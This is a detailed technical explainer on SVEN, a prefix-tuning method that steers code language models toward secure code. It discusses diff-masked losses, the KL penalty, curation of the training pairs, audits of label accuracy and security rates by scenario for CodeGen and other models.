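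Other researchers have adopted the idea, which is some evidence that it is useful. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) applies SVEN's three losses to a model's own weights as a baseline for its method, SafeCoder. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses token-level diffs to restrict a preference loss, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Its synthetic programs average about 18 lines for the insecure versions and 20 for the secure ones, and its masks cover 15.6% of the insecure tokens and 26.1% of the secure ones. The higher share in the secure versions is consistent with fixes adding more code than they remove. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding individual tokens. The paper reports that its training algorithm, PPO, limits how much any update can change the model,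 which can weaken the signal from the critical tokens.

### When security depends on unchanged code

The two versions of a program in each pair differ only in the edited code, so any difference in security must come from the edit. But the prefix has to work on other programs, and the tokens that made one program secure may not make another secure.

One of He and Vechev's tests uses a C program that converts decimal numbers to text. A typical unsafe completion reserves 10 characters for a number and prints it with the format %f, which can produce up to 47 characters. Changing the 10 to 48 would fix this, since C needs one extra character to end a string, and the character mask would mark little more than the new number. But 48 is safe only because of the format and number type, which the fix leaves unchanged. A double, C's larger decimal type, can take more than 300 characters in the same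 format. A prefix that only made "48" more likely would have learned nothing about buffer sizes. With the secure prefix, the model wrote a more general solution in at least some of this test's programs, limiting the number of decimal places and reserving a larger buffer.

The markupsafe.escape example has the same weakness, because whether the secure version deserves its label depends on a line that the mask treats as neutral. The fix works only because the last line returns the variable that the middle line escaped. If the last line fetched the user's text again, the fix would achieve nothing. Even as written, the function may not be entirely safe. A Markdown link whose address begins with "javascript:" contains none of the characters that escape replaces, so it reaches the converter intact. Unless the converter filters such addresses, a visitor who clicks the link runs the attacker's code.

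The model still sees the surrounding code, because the mask leaves the context in place, but it can learn little from the training data about which parts of that context matter. Work on patch detection has tried to supply that information directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* tests inputs that replace the lines next to a change with lines connected to it by control flow or data flow, which determine whether the changed code runs or which values reach it. In the escape example, such a method would keep the last line because it uses the variable that the fix changed.

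Context matters especially for use after free (CWE-416), in which a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it. Neither step is wrong by itself, and the two may be far apart. In one of the two test scenarios for this weakness, plain CodeGen-2.7B wrote secure code 91% of the time, compared with 80% under either He and Vechev's secure prefix or their vulnerable one. A shortage of examples does not obviously explain the drop, since the earlier draft lists 114 training programs for use after free and only 90 for cross-site scripting, where the secure prefix worked almost perfectly. Still, this is one scenario out of 18, and nobody has tested whether the masks caused the drop.

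A prefix can also learn the changed tokens without learning to write a working program around them. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) tested SVEN on generating a page that greets a visitor by name, another case of cross-site scripting. The security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, but the share of single attempts that were both secure and correct fell from 18% to 4%.

### When the edit is not about security

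A diff records every edit the same way, whatever its purpose. Suppose the programmer who added the escape call had also renamed the variable from "content" to "text". The character mask would mark the new name, and both losses would treat it as a feature of secure code. Training would then make "text" more likely as a variable name under the secure prefix and less likely under the vulnerable one.

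Real commits often contain such edits because programmers tidy up code or add features while fixing a vulnerability. One of the collections He and Vechev used was also built by searching commit messages for keywords, which turns up some commits that don't fix a vulnerability. They removed these by hand. When they skipped that step and trained on about 19 times as many pairs, the prefixes were worse.

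Synthetic pairs do not avoid the problem entirely. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, a language model writes both versions of each program, so there are no unrelated commit changes to remove. But the model's instructions do not identify which part of each program is insecure, and the masks cover every difference between the versions. After a round of refinement, 12.7% of the programs labelled secure still had security issues. In those programs, the loss may favour tokens from a fix that does not work.

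The mixed strategy marks whole lines in vulnerable programs, so its masks there are more likely to include irrelevant edits. This matters less for the secure prefix, because the masks on secure programs are more precise.

### When no local edit is enough

The masks are based on the assumption that a programmer can insert a fix at one place in a function. This holds for the weaknesses that SVEN trains on most successfully, such as SQL injection, where the secure version passes the user's text to the database separately from the command. The empty masks described earlier might be expected to weaken the vulnerable prefix for checks that stand on their own line, but the results are mixed. The vulnerable prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's security rate only from 79% to 62% in a bounds-check scenario, but from 29% to 4% in a scenario that requires a null check after allocating memory. The prefix can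 evidently be trained to leave out a check, perhaps because the contrastive loss makes the check's tokens less likely wherever they appear in a secure program.

Fixing other weaknesses requires changes in several places. One test asks for a function that checks whether a user is a moderator, and plain CodeGen often writes the password into the code (CWE-798). With the secure prefix, the model is more likely to read the password from a configuration file. This is better practice, but it only works if the file exists, contains the right passwords and cannot be read by other users. These conditions lie outside the function, so a mask over its tokens cannot cover them.

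He and Vechev's earlier draft gives a different completion for the same task. It hashes the user's name and password and compares the result with a stored value, which they present as more secure than a password in plain text. As printed, the function would crash because an operator is missing. Without that error, it would return True when the two values differ and so admit people with the wrong password. The prefix had made the call to a hashing library more likely. Such calls are typical of secure code, but the security of this function depended on the comparison in the next line.

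Sometimes the code already contains the flaw when the model starts writing. He and Vechev excluded one null-pointer scenario because its prompt led every model to write unsafe code every time. Their training pairs also could not have helped much with fixes that span several functions, because each pair contained only the old and new versions of a single function from a commit. If a fix adds a permission check in one function and passes the user's identity to it from another, the second function becomes a separate pair. Its mask marks the extra argument as the difference between secure and vulnerable code, but the pair doesn't include the check that uses the argument.

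## How does the KL penalty protect the rest of the model's behaviour?

A prefix stays in the attention memory for the whole program, so vectors trained to add an escape call on one line can also affect the brackets, variable names and loop conditions on every other line. In an earlier draft of their paper, He and Vechev warn that fewer programs may compile as security control gets stronger. They address this with the KL penalty, which compares the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's at each token that a fix left unchanged, and increases the loss as the two differ more.

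### Measuring the change

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model has to choose the comparison in a loop that goes through an array:

| Token | Original (Q) | Steered (P) | Term in the sum |
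|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) = −0.092 |
| `<=` | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) = +0.122 |
| `!=` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) = 0 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.029. Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also grows faster than the shift in probability. If the prefix moved 0.2 of probability from `<` to `<=` instead of 0.1, the divergence would be 0.109, nearly four times as large. The penalty therefore discourages large side effects much more strongly than slight ones.

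The usual next-token loss would have been a poor substitute because, on the unchanged tokens, it would train the prefix to imitate the projects the training programs came from. The KL penalty uses the original model's probabilities as the target, including its mistakes. If the original model wrongly writes `<=` in 20% of such loops, the penalty is lowest when the steered model also does so in 20% of them.

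### The inverted mask

The KL penalty reverses the diff mask, so it counts only the tokens whose mask value mₜ is 0:

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) × KL( P(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c) ‖ P(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The first distribution comes from the model with a prefix in memory and the second from the same frozen model without one, so the comparison needs no second model. Because c is the label of the program being processed, the penalty applies to both prefixes. It keeps next-token predictions close to the original model's when the secure prefix is used on secure programs and when the vulnerable prefix is used on vulnerable ones.

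A function with hundreds of unchanged tokens gives the prefix hundreds of examples of where to leave the original model's predictions unchanged. But the penalty can also preserve unsafe behaviour. Suppose a function unsafely opens two files whose names a visitor supplied, and the programmer fixes only one of the calls. The other call is unchanged code, so the penalty pushes the secure prefix to keep the original model's probability of writing it unsafely.

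### The direction of the comparison

Swapping P and Q changes the result. In the loop example the difference is small, 0.029 one way and 0.027 the other. It becomes large when one of the distributions almost rules out a token. The next table shows what happens when one token's probability changes a lot and the other tokens keep their relative proportions:

| Change in the token's probability | Steered relative to original (SVEN) | Original relative to steered |
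|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% up to 10% | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| From 10% down to 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 |

SVEN's KL penalty is large when the steered model writes something the original model almost never wrote, and fairly small when it stops writing something the original sometimes wrote. Removing a token that had a 10% probability adds a penalty of only 0.105, whereas the KL divergence in the other direction would be infinite. SVEN's choice of direction seems sensible for code, because a token with a probability of 0.1% is often a syntax error or an undefined name, while a model that drops one of several valid ways to write a line still writes valid code.

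The steered model could become repetitive, but He and Vechev's counts for CodeGen-2.7B show no sign of this. Out of 450 completions (25 for each of 18 scenarios, averaged over ten runs), about 79 were duplicates with the original model, 75 with the secure prefix and 71 with the vulnerable one. The share that failed to compile or parse was also similar, at 4.4%, 3.7% and 4.6% respectively. These counts reflect the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the direction of the KL penalty contributed.

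Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *ToDi* that both directions of the KL divergence are standard in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one, but they criticise both for treating the whole vocabulary uniformly. *PrivCode++* (2026), on generating code with privacy guarantees, uses the same direction as SVEN. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, use the opposite direction and apply the penalty to every token of the secure program, without a diff mask. Their method differs from SVEN in too many other ways for a comparison to show which direction is better.

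### The combined loss

The full training loss adds the three terms:

L = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

He and Vechev keep the contrastive weight w_CT at 4 for every model. They set w_KL, the weight of the KL penalty, to 1.6 for CodeGen-2.7B.

In the escape function from the training set, 22 of the 27 tokens in the secure version are unmarked. If the prefix disturbed each of them as much as in the loop example, the penalty would add 22 × 0.029 × 1.6, or about 1.03. That is more than the loss of 0.64 that remained at the token "markupsafe" in the earlier example, after the secure prefix had made that token likely. Training would therefore strongly favour a more precise prefix over one that produced the escape call by disturbing the whole function.

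A weight such as 1.6 has the same effect only if an implementation scales the loss terms the same way. The published formulas sum the losses over all tokens, so a long function with a short fix contributes far more penalty than security loss. An implementation could instead average each loss over the tokens it applies to. In a 1,000-token function with ten marked tokens, averaging would make the penalty 99 times weaker relative to the security losses.

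### Finding the balance

He and Vechev varied the contrastive and KL weights on CodeGen-2.7B and measured the security rate and the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. Raising the contrastive weight from 0.25 to 4 strengthened control over security, but going beyond 4 damaged the model's ability to write working code. A KL weight below 1.6 also reduced that ability, and a weight above 1.6 gave the prefixes less control over security.

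The second result is a little surprising, because the penalty and the security losses never apply to the same token. They can still conflict because the same few prefix vectors are in memory at every token. The earlier draft argues that separating the tokens prevents this, but a vector that makes "markupsafe" more likely after one equals sign will have some effect after others. If the penalty is strong enough, a prefix that does very little anywhere gives the lowest total loss.

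The best weight varies by model. He and Vechev use 1.6 for the 350M and 2.7B versions of CodeGen, 2.0 for the 6.1B version, and 3.2 for both InCoder and SantaCoder. They explain only that the models need different amounts of regularisation. Size can't be the whole reason, since SantaCoder, with 1.3 billion parameters, needs twice the weight of the larger CodeGen-2.7B. The earlier draft used much lower weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 for the three CodeGen models. It also used a different selection of training programs and checked whether the output compiled, which is a weaker test of function than running it. For the 350M model in that draft, the security rate peaked at 0.1, and more of the programs compiled at higher weights.

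Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off in Seed-Coder-8B, a code model from 2025. They train LoRA matrices instead of a prefix, and add a fixed bias toward tokens common in secure code during generation. Their full method scored 86.6% on pass@1 and 80.7% on secure-pass@1. Removing the KL term from training lowered these scores to 74.1% and 73.0%. The model wrote fewer working programs, but the share of them that were secure rose from 93.2% to 98.5%. As in SVEN's sweep, setting the KL weight too low reduced pass@1, and setting it too high limited the gain in security.

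The weight of the KL penalty can also change during training. *PrivCode++* starts with a high weight and lowers it exponentially toward a minimum, so that the model first keeps the structure of its code and later has more freedom to change. It also protects different tokens, those that represent the program's syntax. This mask would suit a security method whose main side effect was broken syntax, but it would not penalise a wrong variable name.

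### What the penalty cannot guarantee

In the loop example, moving 0.1 of probability from `<` to `<=` gave a penalty of 0.029. If the array has n elements numbered from zero and the loop stops at n, this shift makes the program read past the end of the array in an extra 10% of cases. If the three tokens had been the variable names `i`, `j` and `k` at the start of a new loop, the same shift would have been harmless, but the penalty would have been the same. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so He and Vechev call it an indirect proxy for functional correctness.

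The KL penalty also gives no protection at the changed tokens, where a prefix can break a program just as easily. Each training program is a single function, usually without the imports at the top of its file. For example, the secure version of the escape function calls markupsafe, but the import isn't included. A prefix could learn to make the model write such calls in files that never import the library, and those programs would crash.

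Small changes can add up, even on ordinary tokens. Suppose a single error breaks a 400-token program, and the prefix raises the chance of an error at each token from 0.01% to 0.1%. The share of working programs falls from 96% to 67%, but the divergence at each token is only 0.0014, about a twentieth of that in the loop example.

A different measurement, the KL divergence D between the steered and original models over whole programs, would give a real guarantee. D equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over programs that the steered model writes itself. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of any outcome, such as passing the unit tests, can differ between the two models by at most √(D/2). If D were 0.02, pass@1 could change by at most 10 percentage points. But a useful prefix has to change the probabilities of some tokens a great deal, and the divergence in the loop example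 alone would exceed 0.02.

SVEN's penalty does not measure D, because it leaves out the changed tokens and because the model reads human-written code during training. Each prediction in training starts from the true preceding code, but when the model generates a program, it has to continue from its own output. If it picks an unusual function on line 3, line 4 begins from a context that may resemble nothing in the training set, and the penalty has not constrained the prefix there. A single wrong token can ruin a program. In an example from the earlier draft, the model with the vulnerable prefix misplaced one closing bracket in a database command. The command then looked for the literal text "%s" instead of the visitor's email address, so the program was useless, though it was also safe from SQL injection. The original model might have made the same mistake.

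The penalty helps with other kinds of programming task only if the prefix's good behaviour carries over from about 1,400 training programs. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that one can't take this for granted. They trained several models with the same KL weight and tested three of them on HumanEval with the token bias switched off. Compared with the original models, pass@1 rose from 52.4% to 62.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 77.4% to 79.6% for Seed-Coder-8B, but fell from 34.8% to 29.4% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Their loss also trains the model to imitate the secure programs, which may explain some of these changes. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) is among the works that cite later evidence of lost function with prefixes themselves.

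He and Vechev suggest optimising for correctness directly, by rewarding the model when its programs pass unit tests. The steered model would write complete programs, and training would make those that pass more likely. This would distinguish a harmless change of variable name from an off-by-one error, and it would account for how the prefix's effect on earlier tokens changes the code that follows. It would also need programming tasks with runnable code and tests, which most single functions taken from GitHub commits don't provide.

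Reinforcement learning of this kind often keeps a KL penalty too, but measures it on text the model has just generated, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes. That brings the penalty closer to D but makes it harder to compute correctly, because changing the model also changes the programs on which the divergence is measured. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that some open-source projects and papers ignore this dependence and so compute at best part of the correct update. SVEN avoids this problem by measuring the divergence on fixed training programs.

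## How can about 800 pairs of programs be enough?

SVEN's training set has 803 pairs of functions from GitHub commits, 380 in Python and 423 in C or C++. He and Vechev randomly assigned nine-tenths of the 1,606 functions to training and the rest to validation. The set covers nine weaknesses, very unevenly:

| Weakness | Functions | Language | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 408 | Python | 18 |
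| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 290 | C/C++ | 188 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 212 | 204 Python, 8 C/C++ | 29 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 156 | C/C++ | 174 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 128 | C/C++ | 112 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 114 | 66 Python, 48 C/C++ | 59 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 112 | C/C++ | 199 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 100 | 82 Python, 18 C/C++ | 33 |
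| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 86 | C/C++ | 128 |

SQL injection accounts for a quarter of the functions and more than half of the Python ones. Functions for the five weaknesses that occur only in C and C++ average about 167 lines, compared with 18 for SQL injection. He and Vechev limited training sequences to 1,024 tokens, which is roughly 100 lines of C at ten tokens a line. Many of the C functions probably exceed that, and the prefix can't learn from a fix that comes after the limit. The C half of the set may therefore be less useful than its size suggests.

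He and Vechev chose nine weaknesses that are on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, that an automated tool can check for, and for which they could find more than 40 fixes. Integer overflow barely qualified, with 43 pairs. A single training run covers all nine, so the same few vectors are trained on both database queries and array bounds.

### What the manual inspection removed

The pairs come from three older collections. CrossVul and Big-Vul start from public vulnerability records and consist mostly of C and C++. VUDENC is a Python collection built by searching GitHub commit messages for keywords. He and Vechev manually inspected the commits covering their nine weaknesses and kept only the pairs that were true security fixes.

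- **A false fix.** VUDENC lists one commit as a fix for path traversal because its message contains words such as "path" and "fix". The commit only changed a directory name in a list of licence folders. Training on it would have taught the secure prefix to prefer one folder name over another.
- **A refactoring mixed into a fix.** A commit to YARA, a tool for identifying malware, fixed a real vulnerability but also replaced one way of testing for a letter with another. The diff mask would have marked both edits.
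- **A fix that works in only one project.** A commit to the network tool tcpdump prevented an out-of-bounds read by calling `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, which exists only in tcpdump. A prefix that learned to write this call would produce code that doesn't compile anywhere else.

The tcpdump pair is labeled correctly, since the old version is vulnerable and the new one is not, but He and Vechev rejected it because what a model would learn from it doesn't apply to other code. Inspection therefore did more than fix wrong labels, and a larger dataset with equally accurate labels could still be worse for training a prefix.

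### Training on 15,207 uncurated pairs

To find out whether the inspection was worth the effort, He and Vechev trained prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B on all 15,207 pairs of functions changed in the commits of the three collections, including the 803 curated pairs. With about 19 times as many pairs, training took about 19 times as long, and the resulting prefixes controlled security less well and did more damage to the model's ability to write working code.

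The larger set probably contained more correctly labelled pairs. If only a quarter of its labels were right, the rate a later audit found for Big-Vul, it would still have had about 3,800 correct pairs. The proportion of correct pairs seems to have mattered more than their number. This is plausible because the diff masks also mark edits that have nothing to do with security.

We can't tell from the experiment how many curated pairs are needed, because quality and quantity changed together. Training on 803 random pairs from the uncurated set would have isolated the effect of quality. He and Vechev also kept the settings from the small set, and a set 19 times as large might have worked better with other loss weights or a longer prefix.

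### Later checks of the labels

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked by hand a random sample of 50 functions that SVEN labels vulnerable. They judged 47 of the labels (94%) correct. The other three functions had changed for reasons unrelated to security. With a sample of 50, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be from 84% to 98%, so about 15 to 130 of the 803 pairs may be mislabeled.

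SVEN's sources score much lower under the same standard. *DiverseVul* (2023) found that 25% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels were correct, and Ding and colleagues cite 47.8% for CrossVul from the same audit. In both audits, a function counts as vulnerable only if the flaw is recognisable in that function alone. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) used a more lenient standard, requiring only that the code be relevant to the reported vulnerability, and reported 54.3% for Big-Vul. SVEN's score is well above even that figure, so the choice of standard hardly affects the comparison.

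Manual labelling does not guarantee this accuracy. The creators of CodeXGLUE, a widely used benchmark, also hired people to label commits, but the audit by Ding and colleagues found its labels only 24% accurate. Its annotators had judged whole commits, and every function changed in a security commit was then labelled vulnerable, whereas He and Vechev selected individual functions.

The 94% figure still comes from this one sample. *CleanVul* (2024) repeats it when comparing SVEN with its own automatically filtered set, which has 8,198 functions and a reported accuracy of 90.6%. *VulValidate* (2026) checks labels more rigorously, by running code, but its corrected datasets are versions of Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul (Ding and colleagues' dataset), not SVEN. None of these audits measures how many of SVEN's masks contain edits unrelated to security, which matters as much for training as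 whether the old function was vulnerable.

### How much the prefixes have to learn from

The security losses ignore unchanged code, so SVEN's 1,440 training functions contain much less security information than their length suggests. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* describes a similar set of fixes for SafeCoder. Programs in that set average 367 tokens, and about 9% of them, or roughly 33 tokens per program, lie in changed regions. As a rough estimate, SVEN's training functions would contain about 48,000 changed tokens at that rate, or some 5,000 lines of code.

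The true number could easily be half or twice that. SVEN's functions are longer, so the edits probably make up less than 9% of them, but its masks cover whole lines in the vulnerable versions. SafeCoder's collection left out commits that changed more than 40 lines, which kept its edits small.

The information is also spread thinly across weaknesses. Integer overflow has 76 training functions, or about 2,500 marked tokens by this estimate. But the amount of data does not predict the results very well. CodeGen-2.7B's secure prefix worked almost perfectly on cross-site scripting with only 90 training functions. With 140 for null pointers, it reached a security rate of 93% in one scenario but only 48% in the other. Cross-site scripting fixes may be easier to learn because they are often a single escape call in a short function.

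### Three explanations

He and Vechev give three reasons why so little data is enough. First, the model still completes code, the task it was built for, and only has to shift its probabilities. Second, training updates a tiny prefix instead of the whole model. Third, the prefix can draw on what the frozen model has already learned about code. They also cite earlier work, including that of Qian and colleagues, in which learned vectors did well with little data. All three reasons are plausible, but the experiments test them only indirectly.

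The claim about the task depends on a contrast with vulnerability detection, which a code model has to learn from scratch. Detection does seem to need more data. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, nearly nine times as many as SVEN, with labels of similar accuracy. In 2024, a code model with 7 billion parameters still scored only 3.09% on it by F1, a measure that combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. But detection differs from completion in many ways, including how rare vulnerable code is in the test. A direct comparison would require training one model on the same 803 pairs for both tasks.

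The number of trained parameters is probably the weakest of the three explanations. The two prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B have 2.6 million parameters in total, or about 55 for every marked token in the estimate above. That is tiny next to the model but enough, in principle, to memorise much of the training set. He and Vechev's fully fine-tuned model lost its ability to write working code, but that test also replaced the prefixes with comments. A later result suggests that training all the weights need not be harmful. One of SafeCoder's tests used security data only from SVEN, mixed with 33,000 ordinary programming examples. Fine-tuning every weight of StarCoder-1B on this mixture gave a security rate of 74.1%, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary examples alone, and pass@1 fell only from 20.4% to 19.2%. The same test on Phi-2, a general-purpose model with 2.7 billion parameters, brought no gain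 in security.

There is better evidence that the model's existing knowledge matters. For example, the secure prefix led the model to use yaml.safe_load, a function missing from the training set. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *SecPI*. They fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on examples containing a stronger model's reasoning about possible weaknesses. Training on security-relevant programming problems raised the share of QwQ 32B's working programs that were secure from 57.5% to 87.5%, and training on problems chosen because they had no bearing on security still raised it to 83.4%. The model apparently knew many of the defences already and mainly had to learn to think of them. However, the stronger model's reasoning may also have taught it something, and this method has little else in common with SVEN.

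The model doesn't seem to need much programming skill, though. CodeGen-350M solved only 6.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, but with its secure prefix it still reached a security rate above 85%. SantaCoder could have been a harder test, because it was trained on too little C and C++ and often wrote programs in those languages that didn't compile. For that reason, He and Vechev left three of the C and C++ weaknesses out of its evaluation.

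### Would fewer pairs do, or more?

The obvious experiment is to train prefixes on 100, 200, 400 and 800 curated pairs and compare the results. He and Vechev did not report this experiment, and the closest later tests use other methods.

Wang, Mündler and colleagues trained on random subsets of their 1,327 examples. With 437 examples, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by almost 10 percentage points, and the share of working programs that were secure rose by more than 20. Adding more examples brought only small gains. Performance on ordinary programming problems fell from about 60% to 52% with the first 437 examples and then stayed nearly constant. If prefixes behave similarly, a few hundred pairs would produce most of the security gain and most of the loss in ordinary performance. But they updated all the weights of a much larger model, and each of their examples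 included a page or more of reasoning, so these numbers may not apply to prefixes.

*Secure-Instruct* (2025) compares two kinds of synthetic training data, with 865 examples of each. Examples generated without first writing a vulnerable version were still highly effective, which suggests that some methods don't need pairs. SVEN needs both the vulnerable and secure versions to compute its masks.

More data helps when it covers something new. SafeCoder added 465 examples from 23 CWEs and six languages to SVEN's set, which raised StarCoder-1B's security rate from 74.1% to 92.1% and Phi-2's from 69.2% to 90.9%. Most of the 60 test scenarios involved combinations of weakness and language from the new data, so the improvement probably came more from the wider coverage than from the larger number of examples. Balancing the data by copying examples of rare combinations until each had at least 20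 also raised StarCoder-1B's average security rate and made it more consistent between training runs, although the copies contained no new information. Raising the minimum above 20 made little further difference.

Those 465 examples came from an automated search of 145 million commits, which replaced manual inspection. Keywords and size limits reduced the commits to about 150,000, and CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the repositories. It confirmed that a vulnerability had disappeared in 1,211 cases. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465, or about one for every 300,000 commits searched. CodeQL can confirm only the fixes its queries recognise, so this approach takes less labour but loses some variety.

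For the nine original weaknesses, the training method may now limit results more than the data does. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) used the same 803 pairs to train LoRA adapters for six newer code models, with a loss that focuses on the changed tokens. It then strengthened the secure direction by subtracting the effect of training on vulnerable code. Secure-pass@1 rose by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points across the six models, and was higher than with newly trained SVEN prefixes on five of them. The pairs evidently contain more usable information than the prefixes capture.

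## How far do the prefixes shift security, and when does the shift hold?

He and Vechev's main test covers the nine weaknesses in the training set. In this test, the secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. The share of insecure programs fell by about 95% in Python and by nearly two-thirds in C. The gains were smaller and less reliable on weaknesses outside the training set.

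### How the test works

The test has 18 scenarios, two for each weakness. He and Vechev adapted them from the unfinished programs in the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues, so the prompts do not come from the GitHub commits that supplied the training data. If that study had a third usable scenario for a weakness, they used it while developing the method and left it out of the test.

For each of the 18 scenarios, they used CodeQL to calculate the security rate of 25 completions sampled at a temperature of 0.4. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds, for a total of 4,500 completions per version of the model. The overall security rate is the average of the scenario rates. Pooling all the programs instead gives almost the same result, 58% without the prefix and 92% with it.

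Ten repetitions make the average precise for these 18 prompts, but they don't measure how the prefix would do on other prompts. Converting three scenarios from C to Python also favoured the method. He and Vechev did this because most of the training programs for those weaknesses are in Python. These three scenarios account for 29% of the overall gain. One of them asks for a program that lists the contents of a directory chosen by a visitor, the task on which every valid C program from Copilot was vulnerable. The prefix worked perfectly on the Python version, but the test doesn't include a C version.

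The results also depend on CodeQL. He and Vechev found errors in two of its official queries. CodeQL's developers fixed the one that missed a vulnerability, and He and Vechev patched the one that raised a false alarm. Other errors may remain, and Dai et al. (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, argue that relying on CodeQL alone limits what we can conclude from such scores.

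### Results by scenario

These are the security rates for CodeGen-2.7B in each scenario, calculated from the average numbers of valid and secure programs. The first eight scenarios are in Python and the other ten are in C.

| Weakness | Task | Original model | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Unsubscribe an email address | 66% | 100% |
| SQL injection | Store a user's message | 97% | 100% |
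| OS command injection | List a directory | 22% | 100% |
| OS command injection | Get information about a user | 8% | 94% |
| Cross-site scripting | Greet a user by name | 28% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | Set up a page template system | 13% | 98% |
| Path traversal | Read a requested file | 91% | 100% |
| Path traversal | Return an image from a folder | 65% | 89% |
| Out-of-bounds read | Look up an array element (a) | 79% | 99% |
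| Out-of-bounds read | Look up an array element (b) | 83% | 100% |
| Out-of-bounds write | Convert decimal numbers to text | 34% | 79% |
| Out-of-bounds write | Copy data between buffers | 100% | 100% |
| Null pointer dereference | Allocate and fill a data structure | 0% | 48% |
| Null pointer dereference | Copy input to a new buffer | 29% | 93% |
| Integer overflow | Generate a random number above 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
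| Integer overflow | Add 100,000,000 to a number | 58% | 80% |
| Use after free | Compute with an allocated buffer | 100% | 100% |
| Use after free | Save data to a buffer and a file | 91% | 80% |

In four scenarios the original model already scored 97% or more, so the prefix had almost nothing to improve. In the other 14, the prefix raised the average from 48% to 90%.

The prefix worked better in Python, where the average rose from 49% to 98%, than in C, where it rose from 67% to 88%. The four scenarios for OS command injection and cross-site scripting account for more than half of the overall gain. Fixes for these weaknesses tend to be small and local, such as passing a command to the operating system as a list of parts instead of one string. The length limit on training sequences may also have cut off some of the C fixes.

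*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern for ordinary prefixes and soft prompts trained on about 140,000 secure Python programs, without diff masks or a contrastive loss. These reduced OS command injection and SQL injection by 92% but did poorly on path traversal and hard-coded passwords. Lee, Kim and colleagues think avoiding those two weaknesses requires reasoning about context as well as recognising patterns. SVEN did better on path traversal, though one of the two scenarios stayed at 89%.

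The only decline was in a use-after-free scenario, from 91% to 80%. At a temperature of 0.1, the secure prefix reached 100% in that scenario. The model's most likely completion was apparently secure, and the insecure programs came from less likely choices.

The security rate counts each distinct program once, so it can be higher or lower than the chance that a programmer's next completion is secure. The difference matters most in scenarios where the model keeps repeating itself. In the second array scenario, the original model wrote only about five distinct valid programs in 25 attempts. If 20 of 25 completions were the same secure program and the other five were different insecure ones, the security rate would be 17%, even though 80% of the completions were secure.

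### A generated example

One of the null-pointer scenarios asks for a C program that reserves a large buffer and copies 100 characters of input into it. The program calls malloc to reserve the memory and stores the result in `buf`. The original model often continues with

```c
fgets(buf, 1024, stdin);
```

If malloc has returned null, fgets tries to write to an invalid address. With the secure prefix, the model is much more likely to check the result before using it:

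```c
if (buf == NULL) {
    perror("malloc");
    exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
}
```

In this example, the model also added a check for whether fgets failed, which the CodeQL query does not require. Both programs read up to 1,023 characters instead of the 100 specified in the prompt, but the security rate does not measure this.

In the other null-pointer scenario, the original model wrote about 230 valid programs over the ten repetitions, and none was secure. With the secure prefix, nearly half were. The prefix can evidently bring out behaviour the model hardly ever shows on its own, though not reliably.

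The secure prefix also improves checks that the original model leaves incomplete. In the first array scenario, the program looks up one of three elements by an index the user enters. The original model often checks only that the index is less than 3, so a negative index still reads outside the array. With the prefix, the model almost always checks both limits.

### Other models

The 350M and 6.1B versions of CodeGen gave similar results. Their security rates were around 60% without a prefix and above 85% with the secure prefix. In the earlier draft, the 2.7B model improved less, from 57% to 82%.

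The method also controlled security in InCoder and SantaCoder, two models trained to fill gaps in a file as well as to continue it. However, He and Vechev left null pointers, use after free and integer overflow out of this test because SantaCoder had trouble with C, and the prefix had done relatively poorly on those three weaknesses with CodeGen. With the secure prefix, CodeGen-2.7B averaged 97% on the remaining 12 scenarios, compared with 92% on the full set, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

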